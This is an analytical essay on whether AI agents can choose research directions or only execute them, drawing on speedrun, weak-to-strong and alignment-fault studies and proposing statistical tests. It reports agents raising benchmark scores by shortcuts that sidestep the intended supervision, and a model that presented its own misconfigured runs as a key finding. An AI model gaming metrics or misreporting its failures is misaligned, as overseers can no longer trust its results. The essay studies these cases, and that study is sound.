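An agent may not need good judgment about which ideas to pursue if experiments take almost no computing and a program can identify the best result. It can then try all its ideas and keep whatever works. If some of the ideas are good, poor judgment wastes only a little computing, and the speed of execution determines how fast research goes.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project shows how well trial and error can work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how the project's agent repeatedly altered the code that trains a small language model. In roughly two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by about 11%. The agent rejected about 97% of the changes it tried, but each attempt required only about five minutes of training on one chip.

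Agents have searched on a larger scale in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error. One track counts training steps and mainly allows changes to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model after each step. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 chip hours. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

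No agent can try everything, because changes interact and so have to be tested in combination. Suppose an agent has 100 possible changes to a training program. At five minutes per test, testing them one at a time takes just over eight hours. Testing every pair takes 17 days, and testing every group of three takes about a year and a half. More chips would shorten the wait, but testing all the larger groups would soon take too long even with them, so the agent has to choose which combinations to test.

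Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, provides evidence that these choices matter. The company entered 18 models in the speedrun, in 153 runs without internet access. The models started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The models mostly came up with the same ideas. Weaker ones rejected ideas after a single noisy run or a failure caused by their own programming error. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together.

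Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared models after the same number of experiments, so their lead didn't come only from running more of them. The comparison uses each model's best run, and two runs by the same model typically ended about 40 steps apart after 100 experiments. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be explained by variation between runs. A search that takes little compute evidently still needs experimental taste, though it can succeed without original ideas, since none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

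### Searches that beat human researchers

In two studies involving Anthropic, agents searched for solutions to problems in AI safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

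$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one can get 80%, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

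Wen and colleagues use the result to question whether agents need taste "or just diversity". Several approaches they had expected to fail worked, so a person with a veto would have rejected good ideas. But people helped create that diversity by giving each agent a different, loosely described starting approach. Without one, the agents settled on a few methods and made slower progress.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found less need for such help. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents looked for a training method that would raise scores on three to five benchmarks without noticeably damaging the model's general abilities. Each training attempt took about half an hour,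 and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents also had many more attempts, since their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only through measurement error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, compared with about one for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per fault.

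For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so luck can't account for the whole result. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and raised the model's score to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

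Chen and colleagues also started 30 searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, and giving the five agents in a team different human ideas didn't help either. But a "research direction" in this experiment was a method of training, such as a new way to teach a model not to flatter, so the agents were choosing an approach, the fourth of the six research decisions. Every search, with or without a human idea, had the same fault to fix and the same benchmark scores to raise, so the result doesn't show that agents no longer need people to set the direction.

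### Who chose the metric

People chose the metric in all these searches. Karpathy decided that a small model's training was worth improving, and the speedrun's organisers decided to count steps. Wen and colleagues picked weak-to-strong supervision because they believed a solution would help people control more capable systems. Chen and colleagues picked ten faults that were already well studied and tested the benchmarks extensively before using them. They point out that agents have "nothing to hill-climb against" when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark.

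The weak-to-strong study suggests that choosing the metric for a search is a sizable job that people need to do more than once. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Both tricks raise the score without using the weak model's judgments, so they don't show how to learn from a weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues had foreseen neither trick, although they had worked hard to make the data resistant to cheating. They kept both sets of problems out of the main search and used them only to test methods that the agents had found elsewhere, a decision that required people who understood what the score was meant to measure.

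They conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Of the six decisions, the third, what counts as an answer, becomes more important because the agents succeed at the fourth and sixth. The newsletter Import AI (2026), discussing the same study, says the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively, since that was the only meaningful role left to people.

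An agent could also search over metrics, for instance by inventing 1,000 measures of safety and improving a model on each. It would then need to tell which improvements mattered. A program could rank them only if somebody had already written down what mattered, so searching over metrics would still depend on somebody making that choice.

### When experiments get expensive

Search also becomes less able to replace choice as experiments become more expensive. Suppose two agents each have $100,000 to find one improvement. The first has an idea that works 3% of the time, about the rate in autoresearch, and the second, which has better taste, 12% of the time. If each experiment costs $c$ and an agent's ideas succeed independently with probability $p$, its chance of finding at least one improvement is

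$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{100{,}000/c}$$

| Cost of one experiment | Experiments the budget buys | Chance of success at 3% | Chance of success at 12% | Average saving per improvement from better taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | $2,500 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 46% | 92% | $125,000 |
| $20,000 | 5 | 14% | 47% | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 3% | 12% | $2.5 million |

At $100 per experiment, both agents are almost certain to succeed, so a benchmark that recorded only whether they succeeded would show no difference between them. At $20,000, the second agent is more than three times as likely to succeed. The last column gives the saving if both agents could continue until they succeeded. The first would need 33 experiments on average and the second about eight, so better taste saves 25 experiments, whatever each one costs.

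Laboratories can often avoid the highest costs by testing an idea on a small model first, but only if the small test predicts what will happen at larger scale. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, so the result may not reflect a flaw in the method itself. Chen and colleagues expect the cost of experiments to become a problem for their own approach, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They propose training a model to forecast which experiments will succeed, which amounts to trying to build research taste.

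### Shallow and deep optimisation

The kind of improvement a search finds matters as well as the number. Cunningham and Shetty distinguish shallow optimisation, which adjusts a setting or swaps in faster existing software, from deep optimisation, which requires a theoretical insight, a new design or an idea from a distant field. One record in the NanoGPT speedrun came from a shallow change that lowered a limit on the model's outputs from 30 to 15. The Muon optimizer, a deep change that people invented during the speedrun, cut training time by 21%, and developers of far larger models have since adopted it. The moderate optimisation that Jaffe and Sherburn saw in *TasteVal* falls between the two.

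Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples from a tree when the robot helping you can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the apples that the agent can reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and nobody pays for human work, the agent will pick quickly at first, but 40% of the apples will stay on the tree however much is spent on it. Running a second copy only picks the same apples sooner. So if a project needs a deep improvement, a larger search by the same agent can't make up for its limited reach.

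The model takes the agent's reach as fixed, but each new generation of agents can reach higher. In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, the community behind the proof assistant Lean certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By December, people could no longer argue, as they might have in April, that agents could not set research directions because their work was shallow.

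Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis solved one of the deepest problems in mathematics, but Claude didn't have to choose the problem. Bernhard Riemann had posed it in 1859, mathematicians had long agreed that it was important, and a proof assistant could confirm a solution. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is strong evidence that Claude can solve a given problem with a mathematician's guidance, but hardly any evidence of whether it would have picked a problem worth solving.

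Depth and direction-setting are therefore separate. Muon was a deep answer to a question that was already part of the speedrun. The researcher in the arithmetic example set a direction when she noticed the bad sums and decided to study them, even if the explanation turns out to be simple.

### Direction as a chain of tasks

A defender of execution scores can also deny that direction-setting is a distinct kind of work. A researcher who sets a direction reads what the field knows, lists open questions, estimates what resources each would take and what it might yield, and picks one. After each result she decides whether to go on. Each of these steps is a task for which somebody could write instructions and a scoring rule. *rTaste* already scores forecasts, and TASTE scores judgments of proposals. On this view, an agent that did every step well would be setting directions well.

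The description of what researchers do is fair, but it is less clear that anyone can specify the tasks in advance. Suppose the model in the arithmetic example used to get 900 of the 1,000 sums right and now gets 700. The researcher plans the obvious steps: choose a mixture of old and new training data, train the model, score it, and repeat. In the second week she reads some of the wrong answers. In most of them the working is correct, but the model has rounded the final number, as doses are rounded in the medical notes. The model can still add, but it learned to round from the notes and now does so in arithmetic, where rounding makes its answers wrong.

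Her question changes from how to restore the arithmetic to which habits a model carries from one subject to another. An agent that followed the original chain could have found a mixture that brought the score back to 900, earned full marks at every step, and never learned about the rounding. Now that she has noticed the rounding, she can write a new chain of tasks that an agent might carry out perfectly, but she could not have written it in the first week. Any finished project looks like a list of tasks because the researcher has already decided what belonged on the list.

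The defender can answer that the first list was incomplete. It should have included a task such as "read a sample of wrong answers every week and report anything odd", which an examiner could score by planting an oddity in the data. This is a good reply about noticing, but the researcher still has to decide whether the rounding deserves the rest of her month more than the original problem does. To score that decision, the examiner has to judge how valuable both questions are. A project with five turning points and four options at each has 1,024 possible routes, and an examiner who wanted to score every decision in advance would have to judge them all.

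Wen and colleagues found some evidence that making agents follow a fixed chain of steps can hurt their performance. The agents had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results and start again. They did worse than agents without prescribed steps, which often ran a small experiment first to check the assumption behind an idea. This observation comes from development runs rather than a controlled comparison, and it concerns how to search for a better score, not how to choose a question. Still, it suggests that part of an agent's skill lies in deciding which task to do next, a decision that the fixed chain took away.

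Doing well at each task also doesn't guarantee doing well at the whole project. If a project depends on ten decisions and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. If it can also catch and undo half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 60%. A test that scores each task separately, from a clean start, doesn't measure this ability to go back and fix earlier mistakes.

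In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did many of the tasks well, including proposing initial hypotheses and engineering. But it would have been hard to predict from separate scores on those tasks that both agents would spend days on approaches that weren't working.

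## What evidence would show that agents can steer research

Scores on separate tasks can't settle whether an agent steers a whole project well, but what laboratories let their agents decide offers some evidence. The companies that build the strongest agents have a lot to gain from handing decisions over to them and can observe the results. They seem to have handed over a great deal of implementation but very few decisions about direction. In 2026, METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading laboratories and, as Kanke reports, saw no sign that any of the four depended on agents to decide its research priorities or how to spend its money. The UK's AI Security Institute described a similar division of labour on 30 November. According to its *Technical primer*, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and decide which ideas and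 results to follow up.

The laboratories' own accounts focus more on the volume of work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided. Writing code is part of the last of the six research decisions, how to implement, so code output could rise eightfold even if people still chose every project.

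### Faster research under human direction

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark scores, computing records, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

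Research can double in pace without agents choosing anything. If people spend a fifth of a project's time deciding what to do, and agents do the rest of the work 2.7 times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/2.7 of the original time, or about half, while people still make every decision about direction. Agents that picked better experiments could produce the same doubling, so the doubling alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

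Evidence that could show whether agents choose projects or only carry them out may exist, but it isn't public. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which covered training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores, analyses of AI speed-up, forecasts and interviews. That list includes no record of whether a person or an agent picked each project, although the interviews may have touched on it.

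Anthropic's safety policy also defines its warning sign by speed. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company will declare "dramatic acceleration" if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously judges that the company's July models pose low catastrophic risk but are plausibly past an early warning threshold. A company could meet both conditions for dramatic acceleration even if people chose all of its projects.

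### Authority and ability

This division of labour doesn't show that agents can't choose well. A laboratory may refuse to let an agent allocate chips because a bad choice is expensive and takes months to detect, or because a person has to answer for the budget. New doctoral students don't control budgets either, even if their judgment is good. A laboratory that never lets an agent choose also never collects the evidence that might lead it to change this policy.

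An agent can also have more influence over research than its formal authority suggests. If a researcher asks an agent for five ideas every Monday and always runs the top one, the agent sets that week's direction, even though the laboratory's records will show a human decision.

Giving agents authority over research would be equally weak evidence that they use it well. A laboratory might give agents control of its agenda in the same year that faster execution lets it run four times as many experiments. If the agents' choices yielded half as much per experiment as people's choices had, the laboratory would still progress twice as fast as before, and its managers might well credit the agents' judgment. Progress would have quadrupled if people had directed all those experiments as well as they directed the earlier ones.

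But perhaps people couldn't have directed so many experiments. If the staff had time to oversee only the original number, progress under human direction would not have increased, and letting the agents choose the experiments was the right decision even though they chose worse than people did. How useful an agent is at steering research therefore depends on who or what would otherwise have steered it.

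### Comparing four ways to choose

A laboratory could test whether agents can steer research by giving several choosers the same brief and comparing the results of their choices. The brief would describe a field, the available equipment and the experiments that have already failed, but it would not specify a research question or a measure of success. It might concern companies that train language models further on specialised text, as in the arithmetic project, without mentioning arithmetic. Each chooser would have $10,000 and two months.

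An agent reads the brief, lists five projects, states what would count as an answer to each, and picks one. A panel of experts does the same using identical documents. Two methods that require fewer resources provide a check on both.

| Who or what chooses | Method | What an agent would show by doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | List five projects and pick one | It could take over some of their choices |
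| A simple rule | Take the obvious next step, meaning the project that most often appears when other researchers and models list follow-ups | Its judgment adds something to what anyone would try |
| Chance | Draw a project from the agent's and experts' lists combined | Its pick is better than an average competent proposal |

Comparing the agent with a simple rule matters because an agent could choose better than chance and still do no better than taking the obvious next step. The laboratory could then choose what to investigate without consulting the agent.

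The same executor has to carry out every project, or a chooser paired with a better programmer will appear to have better ideas. Kanke offers a small-scale example. Two executors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, took turns across the papers, and neither knew which model had proposed an experiment or how highly that model had ranked it. If one executor refused a project or exceeded its limits, the other made one attempt. The system then deleted the submitted results and reran the evaluation on a new machine. In 58 of the 412 completed experiments, however, the executor was a separate copy of the model that had proposed the experiment, and it may have understood that model's proposals unusually well.

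Steering also includes changing course. Once a week, the executor would report to the agent or the experts, who could continue, redesign the experiment, switch to another project or stop. Any money they saved by stopping would go into their next project under the same brief, so stopping at the right time would improve their results. Projects chosen by the rule or by chance would have nobody to revise them, so the executor would follow the original plan until the money ran out. To learn how much an agent gains by changing course, the laboratory could run the agent's first choice a second time under such a fixed plan.

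The laboratory should also run options that the agent and experts rejected, as Kanke did with every proposal. This shows how well each writes a list of projects, separately from how well each chooses from it. Suppose judges rate the results from 0 to 10. The agent's five projects average 5.0 and its pick gets 5.4, while the experts' five average 4.4 and their pick gets 5.8. The experts' pick wins, but the agent wrote the better list. Its pick scored only 0.4 points above its list's average, compared with 1.4 for the experts. The laboratory should probably try having people choose from the agent's lists, which it would have had no reason to consider if it had run only the two picks.

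Running all five projects is expensive. Running the chosen project and one randomly drawn rejected project is enough to estimate the average result of all five, though with more noise. A fresh copy of the agent, or a different expert, should steer the rejected project without knowing its rank, because whoever rejected it might not try hard.

Every project has to count from the moment the chooser registers it, so a project that produces nothing stays in the average with a low score. Judges compare the results under each brief without knowing who chose each project, and different judges compare them again a year or two later.

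### Separating choice from execution

If the same executor carries out every project, the comparison shows who chose better projects for that executor. A laboratory deciding how to divide work between people and agents also has to vary the executor. The table gives invented results for four combinations of chooser and executor with equal budgets. Each figure is the share of projects that judges considered worth their cost.

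| | Agents execute | People execute |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents choose** | 40% | 30% |
| **Experts choose** | 60% | 50% |

The full table shows that agents are 10 points better than humans at execution but 20 points worse at choosing what to investigate. Comparing only all-agent projects with all-human ones would show 40% against 50%, which might suggest that agents are slightly worse at research overall. That comparison would also miss the best arrangement, in which experts choose and agents execute.

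The contributions of choosing and executing may not simply add together. If agents succeeded with only 42% of the experts' questions, they would be better than people at executing agents' questions but worse at executing experts' questions. That could happen if agents tend to propose projects with a clear score to raise, which suit them, while experts propose projects that need more interpretation. Better choices would then add 20 points when people execute but only two when agents do, so the 11-point average would describe neither case.

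Existing studies fill parts of such a table. Si, Hashimoto and Yang filled the right-hand column by having researchers carry out both a language model's ideas and experts' ideas. Kanke's experiments belong in the top left. The shadow evaluations belong in the bottom left because agents worked on other researchers' questions. These studies used different subjects, budgets and judges, so nobody can combine their figures to calculate either effect.

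### How many projects the test needs

Even a skilled chooser will often lose to a worse one, because research outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent's project really does turn out better than the experts' under 60% of briefs, where equally good choosers would each win 50%. A test usually aims for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and for a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. If the true win rate is $p$, the number of independent comparisons required is about

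$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 60%, the formula gives 194 comparisons. It gives 47 for a win rate of 70% and 783 for 55%.

With 194 briefs and four choosers, the executor has 776 projects to run, each with a budget of $10,000. Running one rejected project from each of the agent's and experts' lists for each brief adds another 388, which brings the total to about $11.6 million before paying the experts and judges. Having people execute projects takes far more time. If one person works for two months on each of the agent's and experts' picks, the 388 projects take about 65 person-years. A laboratory might have people execute the picks for only 47 briefs, which would take about 16 person-years, but this smaller comparison would detect only a large difference.

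The test needs more comparisons when judges make mistakes or the comparisons aren't independent. If judges recognise the better project only 75% of the time, a true win rate of 60% will look like 55%, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 194 to 783. If the briefs come in groups of ten from the same field, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1.9 times as many briefs (1 + 9 × 0.1). Kanke allowed for this dependence by computing confidence intervals across the seven papers instead of treating the 415 experiments as independent.

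A win rate also ignores how much better the winner was. Suppose that, across 100 briefs, the experts' projects are worth one unit each to the laboratory, while 99 of the agent's projects are worth half a unit each and one is worth 100. The agent loses 99 of the 100 comparisons but produces about 50% more value. A laboratory should therefore add up the total value as well as count wins, although rare successes make totals very uncertain. If one in 100 of the agent's projects is a breakthrough, a test with 194 briefs has a 14% chance of including none. It is therefore much easier to test whether an agent chooses well on ordinary projects than whether it would have backed a major discovery.

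### Value that appears later

In the arithmetic project, a new mixture of training data would be useful immediately, while an explanation of what further training overwrites might take years to become useful. Judges who see both results after two months will tend to favour the mixture. They could therefore prefer an agent that always chooses quick fixes, even if its choices leave the laboratory worse off three years later.

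The test therefore needs a later round of judging, when judges can check whether the findings held up when someone repeated the work, whether other teams built on them, and whether the laboratory still uses the method. The projects need equal publicity. If the experts present their results at conferences and nobody presents the agent's, later use will partly reflect the presentations.

Another problem with waiting is that the laboratory will have replaced the agent before the later results arrive. Those results are still useful because they show how far to trust the early ones. If the two rounds agree on 65% of pairs, an agent that wins 60% of early comparisons should win only about 53% of the later ones (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35), assuming that the early judges' errors don't favour either side. The laboratory could make the same adjustment when a new agent has only early results. It would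 have to repeat the check from time to time, because newer agents may choose different kinds of projects, which early judges may misjudge in different ways.

A retrospective test avoids the wait for results. A laboratory could take a model whose training data end in, say, early 2024, show it the options that people had at the time, and judge its choices by what has happened since. But like laboratories' records of finished projects, the test would lack results for most of the options that people rejected, because nobody ran them.

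### Judges who share the agent's preferences

Hiding who chose a project doesn't help if the judge shares the agent's preferences. Kanke included an outside model, Grok 4.7, among the auditors, but when a panel of three decides by majority, two judges with a shared preference can outvote the third. Reporting the agent's win rate separately for each kind of judge is more informative. If an agent wins 65% of comparisons judged by models from its own company and 50% of those judged by human researchers, the difference is probably due to the judges' preferences.

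Human experts have shared preferences too. Judging results instead of proposals reduces the influence of these preferences, since a sceptic can change her mind when an odd idea works. Some outcomes, such as whether an effect replicates, barely need a judge.

Judges may also guess who chose a project. Having the same executor write all the reports removes differences in style, but the question may still reveal who chose it. The laboratory can ask judges to guess the source after giving their verdicts, then check whether the agent's projects do worse when judges guess correctly.

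### Training toward the test

Once companies compete on a test of steering, they will train models to do well on it. The easiest way would be to train on the early judges' verdicts, which would teach an agent to choose projects that look impressive after two months. The score could then rise while the later outcomes stayed the same. New briefs each round would stop agents from memorising the answers but not from learning the judges' tastes. Using different judges would help, as would giving more weight to the later outcomes, which arrive too slowly to be a convenient training signal.

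Selective reporting is as much of a problem here as with conference papers. If 20 agents choose exactly as well as the experts, each has a 2.5% chance of seeming significantly better at the 5% level, because half of the false alarms favour the agent. The chance that at least one of the 20 will seem significantly better is therefore about 40%. Whoever runs the test should have the company name its agent in advance and report every attempt, including earlier versions that did badly.

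### Useful to whom

Some questions are valuable only to a particular client. A company that sells a medical model may urgently need to know why the model rounds doses, while a university group would find that question too narrow. A laboratory short of chips may care most about training models with less compute. A judge has to know what the client wants before saying which of these areas deserves resources. The first of the six research decisions depends on the client's wants more than the other five do.

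One solution is to state the client's aims in the brief, although each aim leaves the agent less to decide. For example, "We want to sell to hospitals" leaves most of the direction open, while "We want fewer arithmetic errors in doses" nearly assigns the project. The brief should contain what a new head of research would learn in her first week, including the laboratory's unpublished failures. The experts should receive nothing more, because a panel of employees might otherwise win by knowing the company's secrets.

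The client's staff can then judge whether each result changed anything they did, and outsiders can judge whether it taught the field anything. An agent that won 65% of comparisons judged by the client's staff and 45% of those judged by outsiders would be a good choice for setting that company's agenda but a poor one for a public research funder. Averaging the two figures to 55% would hide this difference, and neither figure would be much evidence of how well the agent would serve a different client.

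### Cheaper evidence

Few organisations could afford the full experiment, but smaller studies can provide some of the evidence. The simplest is to ask researchers which decisions they already leave to AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of tasks for this purpose. The list is based on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to estimate how AI will affect employment. O\*NET describes a computer scientist's work too vaguely to be much help, so Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI laboratory into six categories and more than 60 tasks. The categories follow the research cycle. One covers running experiments and systems, which includes watching a training run for problems.

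Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At level 4, labeled "Leads", a person still makes the initial request, corrects the AI's course and approves the result. On this scale, an AI system could therefore lead on a task that a person had chosen. This matters for predictions that AI will soon lead research, such as an extrapolation relayed by Mowshowitz in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

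The list is most useful when each task is considered separately. If 57 of 60 tasks had a rating of 5 and the three that set the direction had a rating of 1, the average would be 4.8, which looks like nearly complete automation. Epoch AI tried to divide tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about how well AI does them. It acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, and that a list of human tasks would miss any progress future AI systems might make in ways that don't resemble human research.

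Surveys based on such a list would still depend on researchers' impressions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing, the lack of detail in the questions, and earlier findings that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Epoch AI's list would make the questions more detailed but wouldn't fix the other problems.

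Logs of AI use avoid some of the problems of relying on researchers' memory, because they record what researchers actually asked for. Epoch AI suggests sorting usage into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". A laboratory could then check how often researchers took the advice in the second category and what resulted. Researchers probably take the better-looking advice, though, so good outcomes might reflect their judgment as much as the agent's.

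Tossing a coin would solve that problem. Whenever a researcher and an agent recommended different projects and the researcher considered both defensible, the toss would decide which one to run. Only one project would run each time, so the laboratory would have to compare the decisions where the agent's choice ran with those where the researcher's did. To distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 50%, it would need about 390 decisions in each group. If 50 researchers each faced one such choice a month, that would take about 16 months. It would add little cost because the laboratory would have run a project anyway. The researchers would veto any proposal they thought foolish, so the results would cover close decisions and leave out the agent's boldest ideas.

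Trials on an organisation's own work can expose weaknesses sooner. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models against employees' ordinary standards on tasks that included planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent setting the research agenda might have spent the next month investigating that mistaken finding.

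| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by task, as Epoch AI proposes | Which decisions researchers believe they hand over | Whether agents make those decisions well |
| Usage logs | How often researchers ask for direction and take the advice | What would have happened without the advice |
| Trials on real work, as by Hong and colleagues | Whether a plan meets an employer's standard | Whether the question deserved a plan |
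| Shadow evaluations | Whether an agent can pursue an open question that people supply | Whether it would have found the question |
| Small experiments, as by Kanke, with a limited budget | Whether an agent's first picks beat a simple rule | Whether those directions pay off in longer projects |
| Coin tosses between projects | Whether an agent's advice improves close decisions | The value of proposals that researchers veto |

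Much of this evidence would have to come from companies. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that existing benchmarks were insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that the other available information was patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies volunteer. A useful disclosure would include how many projects began with an agent's question, what share of the computing they received, and how many the company later abandoned, along with the same figures for projects that people began.

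More data might not end the disagreement. CSET reports that experts interpret the same evidence differently because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks progress comes mainly from running more experiments could accept that agents are bad at choosing what to investigate and still expect progress to accelerate rapidly. Before a test begins, people on both sides could write down the win rate they expect and the result that would change their minds. That would make the outcome harder to explain away.
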